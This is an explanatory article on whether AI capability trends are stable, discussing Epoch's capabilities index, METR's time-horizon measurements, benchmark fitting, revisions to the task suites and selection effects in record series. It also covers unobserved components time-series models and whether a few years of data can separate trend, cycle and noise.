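# Are the growth trend and the compute slope of AI capabilities stable over time?

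## What it means for AI progress to have a stable trend

Researchers often forecast AI progress by plotting the scores of successive models against release date or the amount of computation used in training, fitting a line, and extending it into the future. This assumes that the slope of the line will last. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists as the method's main limit that extrapolation cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. So it matters whether the slope has held so far, how widely the scores scatter around the line, and whether there are enough scores to tell.

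Whether the trend holds can shift forecasts of AI capabilities by years. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate the delay if compute growth slows as OpenAI's spending projections imply. If the past trend continued, AI systems would succeed half the time on month-long software tasks in 2029. With the slowdown, they would reach that level in 2033, and an 80% success rate on the same tasks would be delayed by seven years.

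Safety rules also depend on the slope. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each define a danger threshold for automated AI research by comparing the speed of progress with a past or expected rate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common threshold, which a model crosses if it makes progress at five or more times the trend rate for at least three months. The paper leaves open whether "trend" means 2018–2024 or 2024 alone. A trend of 6 points a year on some index would put the threshold at 30 points a year, while a trend of 14 would put it at 70.

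### The data and the three quantities

Measures of AI capabilities start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks on which a model scores between 0 and 100%. A benchmark stops being informative once models get nearly everything right, so long-run studies mostly use two other measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score per model, which the research institute Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. Epoch fixes the index's arbitrary scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. The time horizon, from the research organisation METR, is the length of task that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. It measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model runs. In its January update, METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320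 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the training compute of the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

Most of the trend lines are fitted to a frontier series, which has one point for each model that set a new record score. Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026 with an ECI of about 156, is not in the series, because GPT-5.4 Pro had reached 158.6 the month before.

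The trend growth rate is the first of three properties of such data that may or may not be stable. It is how fast the underlying level of a capability measure rises per year, excluding temporary movements. Epoch AI finds that the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer). The rate for non-reasoning models is 6 points a year.

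The scaling slope is how much a capability measure rises for each tenfold increase in training compute, other things equal. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, estimated it from families of models that share a training recipe but differ in size. The estimate comes to 0.39 units per tenfold increase on the paper's original scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on that scale and 20 points apart on the ECI, so the slope is roughly 9.2 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute.

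Volatility is the typical size of the random movements around or within the trend. The thirteen ECI records from September 2024 to June 2026 are on average about 1.2 points away from a straight line fitted to them, which is roughly what the frontier gains in a month. GPT-5 Pro is the furthest from the line, about 2 points below it. Volatility can change while the growth rate stays the same. If the typical distance from the line grew to 4 points, the best forecast for next year would not change, but a reasonable margin of error would be more than three times as wide.

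### Doubling times and the choice of scale

Time horizons and training compute grow by multiplication, and this is why researchers plot them on a logarithmic scale. The base-10 logarithm of 10 is 1, of 100 is 2, of 1,000 is 3, so that equal steps on the axis stand for equal multiples. A quantity that doubles at regular intervals forms a straight line there, and its doubling time fixes the slope. To turn a doubling time of *d* days into a yearly factor:

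yearly factor = 2^(365/*d*)

METR reports a doubling time of 196.5 days for the whole period since 2019, which is growth by a factor of 3.6 a year. The doubling time falls to 131 days (a factor of 6.9 a year) if only models since 2023 are counted, and to 89 days (a factor of about 17 a year) if only models since 2024 are counted. Training compute that grows fivefold a year doubles every 5.2 months, or grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, since the base-10 logarithm of 5 is 0.7.

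These differences of a few days in doubling time become large when the trend is extrapolated. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 320 minutes. If that grows by a factor of 3.6 per year, it will reach about 70 hours in two years, or just under two working weeks. If it doubles every 89 days, it will reach about 1,600 hours, or forty working weeks. The gap comes entirely from the choice of starting year for the trend, which would not matter if the growth rate had been constant.

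Whether growth is constant depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a time horizon doubles at equal intervals, from 1 hour to 2, then 4, then 8. Its logarithm grows at a constant rate, but the gains in hours are 1, 2 and 4, so the curve in hours bends upwards. The ECI has no natural unit that would settle which scale to use. Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, meaning that a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it, but adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a straight line in the ECI would be an exponential in hours.

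A dispute over METR's data depends partly on whether a curve is fitted to the time horizons in minutes or to their logarithms. METR fits a straight line to the logarithms. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve to the horizons in minutes and finds that its steepest point had already passed, in June 2025. The sigmoid misses the data by about 5 minutes on average, compared with about 18 for METR's exponential, though Ge and colleagues say the two errors are not directly comparable. An error of 5 minutes is trivial for a model with a horizon near three hours, but it is about 100% for GPT-4, whose horizon METR then put at 5.4 minutes. Fitting in minutes therefore gives the few longest horizons nearly all the weight, while fitting in logarithms spreads the weight over all models.

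METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that sigmoids were left out because the lower part of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data produce very different ceilings. The early sigmoid fit implied a ceiling of about 200 minutes, since a sigmoid levels off at twice its height at the steepest point, and record models had horizons near 100 minutes around June 2025, when the fitted curve was steepest. Later measurements exceed that ceiling. METR estimated 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though with a wide margin of error, and in May 2026 it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The more general claim of Ge and colleagues, that the data alone could not rule out either shape, is harder to dismiss.

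### Four ways for a trend to change

When a new record lands well above the old line, at least four different things may have happened.

A level shift is a one-off jump after which growth continues at the old rate. A sudden slope change is a lasting change in the growth rate. In a slow drift, the growth rate moves up or down in small steps that follow no formula. In smooth curvature, the growth rate changes continuously according to a fixed rule, as in a quadratic or exponential curve. Such growth can be faster than linear, or slower, as in the upper half of a sigmoid.

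The series below are invented. In each the frontier stands at 100 points in year 0, after rising by about 10 points a year.

| | Year −2 | Year −1 | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 80 | 90 | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 |
| Level shift | 80 | 90 | 100 | 115 | 125 | 135 |
| Sudden slope change | 80 | 90 | 100 | 115 | 130 | 145 |
| Slow drift | 79 | 88 | 100 | 114 | 127 | 137 |
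| Smooth curvature | 81 | 89 | 100 | 115 | 136 | 164 |

Something has clearly changed in year 1, since 115 is far from 110 if records scatter by 1.2 points, but nobody can tell what. The four altered series are within a point of each other, and the small differences in earlier years are no bigger than ordinary scatter. Two years later the slowest and fastest series are 29 points apart, about two years of growth at the ECI's recent pace. The level shift and the slow drift are still only 2 points apart then, although the level shift implies growth of 10 points a year from there on and the drift doesn't imply such a definite rate.

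Real data show the same ambiguity. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on four capability measures. The curves included a single straight line, a line with one break, separate lines for reasoning and other models (which allow both a jump and a new slope), a quadratic, an exponential, and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. On the three measures where progress had sped up, several of the faster-than-linear curves predicted later scores well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

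A temporary slope change can also end up as a level shift. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's January update, puts the recent growth in time horizons at tenfold a year, against 3.3-fold under the older estimate, and expects a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Suppose the fast growth lasts two years and the old rate then returns exactly. Horizons would from then on stay about nine times higher than the old trend predicts. This would look like a slope change during the two years of fast growth, but like a level shift by 2035.

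Anterola and colleagues insist that the reference trend must come from a fixed period, because a rolling trend would hide slow drift. Under continuous acceleration, the rolling trend would rise along with the data, so no single model would ever look five times faster than trend, however much the pace had increased overall.

Even a long straight trend line may be made up of curves that level off. Ge and colleagues model capability as a product of several technologies, each of which follows its own sigmoid. Ordinary language-model training would be one such technology and reasoning another. The product grows exponentially until the first technology levels off. Its growth rate then drops each time one does, and growth stops after the last. In this model, steady exponential growth requires new technologies to keep arriving on time. They have arrived often enough in the past decade to give some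 reason to expect more, but extending the straight line still assumes future inventions.

### Where the growth comes from

Growth over time and the effect of compute are linked by simple accounting. Ho and colleagues write the capability *C* of a model as

*C* = *k* · log *F* + *b*

where *F* is training compute, *k* is the scaling slope and *b* stands for the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms let a model reach the same *C* with less compute. As long as *k* stays fixed, the yearly change is

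yearly capability growth = scaling slope × yearly growth of log compute + algorithmic progress

With a slope of 9.2 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute, and compute growing by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, compute contributes about 6.4 points a year. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress, *b*, adds 0.297 of their units a year, or 7.1 ECI points. The total of 13.5 is close to their directly measured trend of 0.55 units, or about 13 points. This match doesn't independently confirm the estimates, because they calculated *b* by subtracting compute's contribution from capability. The split between compute and algorithms is also much less certain than the total. Their estimates of the compute slope, *k*, range from 0.12 to 0.20 across three families of Meta's LLaMA models, and the compute needed for a given capability may be falling anywhere from hardly at all to fiftyfold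 a year.

The trend can therefore change while the scaling slope does not. Suppose compute growth slows from fivefold to 2.2-fold a year, which halves its logarithm. The compute part of the trend then halves to 3.2 points a year, and the trend falls from 13.5 to 10.3, although a tenfold increase in compute still raises capability by the same amount. If the scaling slope halved instead, the compute part would also fall by 3.2 points, but faster algorithmic progress could make up the difference, and a plot of capability against time would not show the change.

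How far the trend would fall in a compute slowdown depends on whether the two parts are independent. Whitfill and colleagues make the strong assumption that algorithmic progress depends on compute, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need compute. In their model, halving the growth of compute also slows algorithmic progress and halves the growth of the time horizon. In the example, the trend would drop to under 7 points a year instead of 10.3. Their assumption also rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own software ever faster without additional hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) studies that possibility, so it must attribute only a share of observed horizon growth to software and exclude what came from larger training runs.

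If the scaling slope *k* also changes, the yearly change has a further term, the change in *k* multiplied by log *F*, and an improvement in algorithms is worth more at one scale of compute than at another. Ho and colleagues describe this as the most important weakness of their estimate. The compute needed for a given capability might be falling faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but they assumed equal rates because they did not have enough data to test for a difference.

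## How capability is measured, and how the measure can change the trend

The ECI and the time horizon both come from a fitted curve. Changing the tests, the curve or the selection of models can steepen or flatten the trend even when no AI system has become better or worse.

### From benchmark scores to the ECI

Ho and colleagues give every model a capability *C*, and every benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness *α*. Together these predict the model's score on the benchmark:

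score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

The function σ is the logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With *α* = 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, two units above 88%, and three units above 95%. Each further unit adds less to the score because fewer unsolved questions remain. The steepness, *α*, depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, *α* is large, and scores rise from near 0% to near 100% over a narrow range of capability.

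A table of maths scores from Epoch AI shows how the equation can compare models that have no test in common. Meta's LLaMA-13B scored 21% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. GPT-5 scored 87% on a much harder mock competition paper. GPT-4o mini took both tests, scoring 91% on GSM8K and 7% on the competition paper. For simplicity, this example sets *α* to 1 for both tests. GPT-4o mini is then 2.3 units above the difficulty of GSM8K and 2.6 units below that of the competition paper, so the two tests are 4.9 units apart. LLaMA-13B is 1.3 units below GSM8K and GPT-5 is 1.9 units above the competition paper, so GPT-5 is about 8.1 units above LLaMA-13B.

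Epoch fits all capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses at once, by least squares, rather than building such chains one by one. The version behind that table used 1,123 scores from 147 models on 39 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. Some links between benchmarks are weak. Only five models in the table have scores on both GSM8K and the competition paper, and all five scored at least 82% on the first and at most 7% on the second. Near these extremes, small changes in score have a large effect. If GPT-4o mini had scored 95% on GSM8K instead of 91%, the two tests would be 0.6 units further apart. The joint fit is more reliable than this one link because it also uses other benchmarks of intermediate difficulty.

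The equation does not determine the scale's unit or zero point. Doubling every *C* and *D* while halving every *α* changes no prediction, and neither does adding 100 to every *C* and *D*. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. Epoch fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and GPT-5's at 150. Both models set records when they were released, 413 days apart, so the frontier's pace between June 2024 and August 2025 is 17.7 points a year by definition. If new benchmarks showed that the two models were closer in capability than previously estimated, the index would still put them 20 points apart, and the gaps between all other models would widen.

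### How far old scores move

Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks jointly, so adding a new one can change existing scores, and it warns that a model's score may shift slightly even when that model's own results have not changed. The table below compares the earlier index, whose newest models date from September 2025, with Epoch AI's values of 1 September 2026.

| Model | Earlier ECI | ECI in September 2026 | Change |
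|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 126.2 | +0.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 126.7 | 126.5 | −0.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | 136.5 | 137.6 | +1.1 |
| o1 | 140.8 | 142.7 | +1.8 |
| o3 | 144.1 | 147.1 | +2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 139.9 | 143.0 | +3.1 |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 134.9 | 140.6 | +5.7 |

Part of this change may come from how the two tables list models. The earlier table has separate entries for different reasoning settings (how long a model may think before it answers), while the later one has a single score per model. That can't explain the change for Kimi K2, which has only one entry in each table. Its score changed the most, by the equivalent of about five months of frontier growth at the recent pace.

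These shifts are large enough to change a slope measured over a short period. In the earlier table, the frontier rose 9.2 points between o1 (December 2024) and GPT-5 (August 2025), or 14.4 points a year. In the later table, the same two models are 7.3 points apart, or 11.5 points a year.

GPT-4's score has hardly moved, but it is still uncertain. Its 90% interval in the September table runs from 120.8 to 130.1, three times as wide as o3's. The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is also hard to estimate. Few models do well on them yet, so most scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think the fit therefore overestimates how hard these benchmarks are.

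### METR's time horizon

METR ties difficulty to human working time instead of inferring it from the scores. Its current suite has 228 software tasks. Skilled people attempt them against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no usable time, a researcher estimates one. Each AI model then attempts each task, typically eight times, and METR fits a curve to the successes and failures:

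probability of success = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, and METR estimates *h* and *β* separately for each model. This is the ECI's equation with log *h* in place of capability and log *t* in place of difficulty. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is *h* · (1/4)^(1/*β*), which is a quarter of *h* if *β* is 1 and a sixteenth if *β* is 0.5. METR uses release dates only afterwards, when it fits the trend line.

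A single curve is fitted to tasks ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, so failures on trivial tasks can affect a horizon of many hours. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's record to show success on every task under 15 minutes, and the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The altered record was strictly better, but without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the curve could drop more steeply, and it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

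### The revisions of January and March 2026

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the task suite from 170 to 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, mostly because the descriptions were confusing, the scoring was faulty or models could cheat. Estimated time horizons fell for older models, by 35% and 57% for the two GPT-4 versions, and rose for newer ones, by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.5.

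The new suite made the trend steeper. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for models since 2024. The new suite lowered the horizon of the first GPT-4 from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 and raised that of GPT-5 from 138 to 214, so the doubling time between those two models fell from 188 days to 148. Only the doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed the same, at 196 days, and for that estimate METR reused the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which it had not retested.

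METR also switched to different testing software, but this made only a small difference. It attributes most of the change to the tasks, and thinks the new ones probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. For models since 2023, the new doubling time of 131 days is just inside the old estimate's margin of error (129 to 211 days). This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because the margin allows for an entirely new set of tasks, while the two suites share most of theirs.

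The correction of 3 March 2026 worked in the opposite direction. METR's fitting procedure had included a penalty on *β*², which made all the curves slightly too shallow. Most tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so the data mainly constrain the curve at shorter task lengths, and a shallower descent from there reaches 50% at a longer task length. For a weak model, most tasks are longer than its horizon, and a shallower curve moves the 50% point to a shorter task length. The mistake had therefore widened the gap between strong and weak models. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less.

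Lowering the last horizon by the full 20% makes little difference to a long trend. At one doubling every 89 days, two years contain 8.2 doublings. The reduction leaves 7.9 and lengthens the doubling time to about 93 days. The choice of tasks in January had a much larger effect.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's equation assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time the task takes a human, so going from 3 minutes to 30 adds as much difficulty as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested this assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems.

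They compared two statistical models with a version of METR's method in which all systems share the same *β*. The simpler model replaces the straight line with a spline, a flexible curve of smoothly joined pieces, constrained here never to fall. All systems share the spline, so it shows how human time converts into difficulty for AI. The other is an item-response model, a type used for school tests, which estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. A task's difficulty is the spline's value at its human time, plus a deviation it shares with similar tasks (its family) and a deviation of its own.

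The item-response model also accounts for correlation between repeated attempts at the same task. If attempts were independent, a system would succeed every time or fail every time on about 60% of tasks. The actual figure is 83%, so eight attempts at one task provide far less information than one attempt at each of eight tasks.

The fitted difficulty hardly rises for tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long. A system that completes half the 3-minute tasks therefore needs only a modest improvement to complete half the 30-minute ones, but a much larger improvement to then complete half the 300-minute ones.

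To check that the flexible curves were not just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. They scored the predictions by 12 measures, combining four scoring rules with three ways of weighting the tasks. Both of their models beat the baseline on all 12, and the baseline itself beat METR's usual method on 11. But much of the gain comes from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For most individual systems, the difference is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and for the strongest ones the fitted curves nearly coincide.

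The frontier crossed the flat stretch between March 2023, when GPT-4 came out with a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about an hour. This period includes the months in 2024 when growth on several capability measures sped up. Suppose ability grows at a constant rate that normally doubles the horizon every 200 days. Going from 2 to 30 minutes takes 3.9 doublings, which would normally take about 780 days. If difficulty rises only a quarter as fast over that stretch, the frontier crosses it in 195 days, and horizons seem to double every 50 days. After 30 minutes, the doubling time returns to 200 days. A chart of horizons would then show a level shift, although ability had grown at the same rate throughout.

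This can't fully explain the fast growth in METR's series. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months apart, are both beyond the stretch, with horizons of 60 and 320 minutes in the January table. That is a doubling every 113 days, or every 130 if the March correction lowered the later value by the full 20%. Two uncertain points are too few to establish a trend, but the pace between them is well above the long-run average.

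The flat stretch distorts METR's own chart less than one might expect, because METR's equation ignores it and the resulting horizons track ability more closely than time. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the abilities from their item-response model to fit METR's axis, the two series were almost identical (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's horizons matched these abilities more closely than they matched Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons. The flat stretch is therefore mainly a problem for interpreting METR's horizons as minutes. A speed-up in METR's published series also appears in the abilities, and it would look even sharper in horizons that accounted for the flat stretch.

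Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth itself, which they call entirely empirical. They also assume that the tasks represent real software work and that the human times have a consistent meaning. The roughly straight relationship found above 30 minutes may not hold for longer tasks. A suite that included tasks taking weeks could have flat or steep stretches of its own.

### When the hard tasks run out

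A time horizon estimate is reliable only if the suite has enough good tasks near that length. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post about the original suite, points out that frontier models in 2025 had time horizons of 1 to 4 hours, a range in which METR had just 14 tasks. The January revision raised the number of tasks of at least 8 hours from 14 to 31, but METR has measured human times for only 5 of the 31 and estimated the rest. No task is longer than 30 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the larger suite as nearly saturated.

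Near the top of the suite, small differences in success rate produce large differences in the horizon. By METR's equation, a model with *β* = 1 that succeeds on 80% of 16-hour tasks has a horizon of 64 hours. At 85% the horizon is 91 hours, and at 90% it is 144. The suite has so few tasks of that length that one or two lucky results could account for the difference, and it has no 64-hour tasks to check the estimate against.

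Claude Opus 4.6 came close to this situation. METR put its horizon at just under 12 hours with all the tasks, but at 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available ones. Almost all of the difference came from five of the 228 tasks, the machine-learning research tasks in RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the model is simply good at this type of work.

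Errors in the human times have a similar effect. METR finds that 80% of its estimated task lengths are within a factor of four of the true value. The longest estimates are probably too high, because tasks whose lengths were overestimated are more likely to end up among the longest. METR's rough correction for this lowers frontier horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%.

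All these problems are worst for the newest models. These models sit at the end of the trend line, where an error changes the slope more than it would in the middle. Writing for METR (2026), one of the method's main authors thinks many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

### Record-setters and release dates

A frontier series is suited to measuring how fast the frontier moves, but keeping only the record-setting models biases the data. Among several models of similar ability, the one with the luckiest measurement is most likely to count as the record. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash entered Epoch's series of non-reasoning records in December 2024 at 135.2, with a 90% interval from 124.3 to 136.9. It would not have been a record if its score had fallen in the lower three-quarters of that interval.

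A constant upward bias raises the whole trend line without changing its slope. The slope gets steeper if the bias grows, for instance because more companies compete. Suppose measurement errors have a standard deviation of 1 ECI point. The best score from two equally capable models will then be 0.6 points too high on average, and the best from ten will be 1.5 points too high. Going from two contenders to ten would add about a point to the frontier without any progress, which is small compared with the trend of 14 points a year. Shrinking measurement errors would have the opposite effect on the slope, and the intervals around the oldest records are among the widest.

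The spacing of the records matters more. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led the ECI for roughly a year. Since then, the lead has changed 17 times, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. As a result, nine of the ten records behind Epoch's trend for non-reasoning models fall within a single year, from February 2024 to February 2025. The other record, GPT-4, came eleven months earlier and largely determines the slope.

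The line through the ten non-reasoning records rises by 6.4 points a year with GPT-4 and 10.8 without it. Moving GPT-4's score to the lower end of its interval gives a slope of 8.8, and moving it to the upper end gives 4.7. The contrast between 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models therefore depends heavily on one model from 2023. GPT-4 was far ahead of other models at the time, so there is no good reason to exclude it, but its influence makes the line weaker evidence than ten points would suggest.

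METR's series is also selective because limited capacity leads METR to measure some models late and skip others. In January it retested only 14 of the 33 models in the old series, which reduced the number of records from 17 to 11.

A chart of capability against time plots each model at its release date, which the company chooses. If every company held its models back for three months, the trend line would shift three months later but keep the same slope. If the delay grew from three months to nine over two years of progress, that progress would be spread over two and a half years on the chart, and the measured growth rate would fall by a fifth.

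### Do equal steps mean equal progress?

A more basic objection is that no scale of AI capability has meaningful intervals. Ten degrees Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature. Nobody has shown anything comparable for ten ECI points, and without it, "faster progress" might only mean that the units have become smaller. The benchmark scores alone can't establish Epoch's claim that the scale is linear. Define *c* = e^*C* and *d* = e^*D*. Then

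σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)) = *c*^*α* / (*c*^*α* + *d*^*α*)

The two measures of capability, *C* and *c*, give the same predicted score for every model on every benchmark, but if *C* rises linearly over time, *c* rises exponentially. Benchmark results can't show which is the true measure, so whether progress is steady or accelerating depends partly on the choice of units. Changing the units alters the size of the gaps between models but not their ranking.

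A smooth change of scale can gently bend a straight trend line, but it can't create a sudden change in slope. The scale can produce such a break only if it has a kink at the level frontier models had reached on that date. The flat stretch in METR's tasks could be such a kink, and so could any point where an easy set of tests gives way to a harder one. But a scale built from other tests should have its kinks elsewhere, so a break that appears at about the same time on several differently built scales is harder to dismiss as an artifact of measurement.

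Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the ECI's growth rate nearly doubled from April 2024 and that the growth rate of METR's time horizon rose by 40% in October 2024. The ECI infers task difficulty from scores on dozens of benchmarks, while METR bases it on human working time, so the two measures do not share an obvious flaw.

The two measures are also not independent of each other, because both use the logistic curve and cover many of the same AI systems. Test writers also tend to target what current models can almost do. If tests from 2024 onwards favoured the multi-step maths and programming that reasoning models are good at, the ECI would have favoured those models just as they arrived. Ho and colleagues found a hint of how this could happen. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the equation predicts on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves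 images, so the mix of benchmarks affects which developer appears to lead.

METR's series since 2023 is less exposed to this, because old and new models were tested on mostly the same tasks. It is still exposed to some extent, because the tasks that decided models' horizons changed as the models improved, from single actions to longer tasks that require many steps in a row. A model that had become slightly more reliable at each step could gain a great deal on the longer tasks.

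## Separating trend, cycle and noise with unobserved components models

Fitting a straight line to a capability series treats every departure from the line the same way. A score 3 points above the line could be a measurement error that has no bearing on next year's models, a permanent gain, or the start of faster growth. An unobserved components model estimates how much of each departure is due to each of these. Economists developed such models to separate an economy's long-run growth from its booms and recessions, and most of what is known about how the models fail also comes from economics.

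### The equations

In *Univariate detrending methods with stochastic trends* (1986), the econometrician Mark Watson split US output into two parts. One is a trend that grows at a fixed average rate but also receives random shocks, and the other is a temporary part that tends back towards zero. Andrew Harvey, another econometrician, used a more general form in which the growth rate can also change:

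*y*ₜ = μₜ + *c*ₜ + *e*ₜ

μₜ = μₜ₋₁ + *g*ₜ₋₁ + *u*ₜ

*g*ₜ = *g*ₜ₋₁ + *w*ₜ

The first equation splits the observed score *y* into a level μ, a cycle *c* and noise *e*. In the second, the new level is the old level plus the slope *g* (the trend growth rate) and a shock *u*. In the third, the new slope is the old slope plus a shock *w*. The three shocks *e*, *u* and *w* average zero, and their variances, *E*, *U* and *W* respectively, determine how the series behaves.

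Suppose each time step is a year and a shock of 2 points occurs. If it is noise, it changes only one score. A level shock raises every later score by 2 points. A slope shock raises the level by 2 points after one year, 4 after two and 10 after five. A level shift is therefore one large *u*, a sudden slope change is one large *w*, and slow drift is a run of small *w*'s. Smooth curvature has no exact counterpart, but a run of slope shocks with the same sign can approximate it.

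Setting a variance to zero removes that kind of shock and gives a simpler trend:

| Variances | Trend | Forecasts after a permanent-looking surprise of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| *U* = 0, *W* = 0 | Straight line | Stay close to the old line |
| *U* > 0, *W* = 0 | Random walk with drift | Move up by up to 5 points, with the same growth |
| *U* = 0, *W* > 0 | Smooth trend | Move up and grow faster |
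| *U* > 0, *W* > 0 | Local linear trend | Move up and grow somewhat faster |

Whether the trend growth rate is stable therefore depends on *W*. If *W* is zero, growth has a constant average rate, however much the level varies. The manual for *ucm*, a command that fits these models in the statistics package Stata, lists eleven versions based on Harvey's work, including some without noise or without any trend.

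A slope that follows a random walk has no long-run value to return to. If growth has just risen from 10 points a year to 16, the best forecast is 16 for every future year. *Multivariate Bayesian Structural Time Series Model* (Jammalamadaka, Qiu and Ning, 2018) instead uses a slope that moves back towards a long-run value. If that value is 10 and half the gap closes each year, the forecast for growth is 13 next year and 11.5 the year after. This version suits the view that the recent speed-up will fade, but estimating the long-run value and the speed of return requires several episodes in which growth left its usual rate and came back, and AI data contain at most one.

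### What a cycle could mean for AI

The usual equation for the cycle is a second-order autoregression, in which each value depends on the previous two:

*c*ₜ = φ₁*c*ₜ₋₁ + φ₂*c*ₜ₋₂ + *v*ₜ

The shock *v* starts a swing, and φ₁ and φ₂ determine how it develops. If φ₁² + 4φ₂ is negative, the cycle overshoots zero and swings back, with a period of 2π / arccos(φ₁ / 2√(−φ₂)) steps. With each step, the swing's amplitude shrinks to √(−φ₂) times its previous value.

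In *Why Are Beveridge-Nelson and Unobserved-Component Decompositions of GDP So Different?*, Morley, Nelson and Zivot (2001) fitted this equation to quarterly US output from 1947 to 1998. In the standard version of the model, they estimated φ₁ at 1.53 and φ₂ at −0.61, which implies a period of almost eight years. Without new shocks, a swing would shrink to 78% of its size each quarter and nearly vanish long before completing one period. Only new shocks keep the cycle going, which is why booms and recessions are irregular.

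For AI, a cycle would be a temporary deviation above or below the trend. Model generations could produce one if companies trained a much larger model every year or two and released small improvements in between. Hardware deliveries could too, if several companies received new chips at about the same time. A burst of research might bring forward discoveries that would otherwise have come a year later, leaving fewer for the following year.

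But a burst of progress is a cycle only if slower growth later cancels the gain. Ge and colleagues attribute much of the improvement of the past two years to reasoning, which follows its own sigmoid in their model. When that sigmoid levels off, the growth rate falls back, as it would in a cycle, but the gain is permanent and belongs to the trend. The difference is particularly hard to see in a frontier series because a record never falls, so even a true cycle can return to trend only through a period of slow growth.

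### Why four years are too short

Economists need decades of data to measure a cycle of several years. An example in the Stata manual estimates the cycle in monthly US unemployment rates from January 1948 to January 2011. The estimated period is 67 months, with a 95% interval from 53 to 82 months. The 63 years of data contain about eleven such cycles, but the interval is still more than two years wide.

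The ECI's frontier series covers three and a half years, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to September 2026. It would contain less than two-thirds of a cycle like the one in unemployment, and fewer than two cycles of two years each. The early part of the series also can't show cycles shorter than a year, because the next record came eleven months after GPT-4.

More frequent measurements would help identify short cycles but not long ones. *A Time Series Approach To Player Churn and Conversion in Videogames* (Fernández del Río, Guitart and Periánez, 2020) used only about two and a half years of data on a mobile game, but the data were daily, so any weekly pattern could repeat about 136 times. Even daily ECI scores would show a four-year cycle only once.

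A cycle seen once can look like a change in trend growth. Suppose the trend rises by 14 points a year and a four-year cycle takes the frontier from 2.5 points below the trend to 2.5 above it and back. The frontier would gain 33 points in the two years from trough to peak, or 16.5 a year, and 23 in the next two, or 11.5 a year. An observer could report a speed-up after the first two years and a slowdown after the next two. Both reports would describe the growth in the data accurately, but the observer would have to see the pattern repeat to learn that the trend had not changed.

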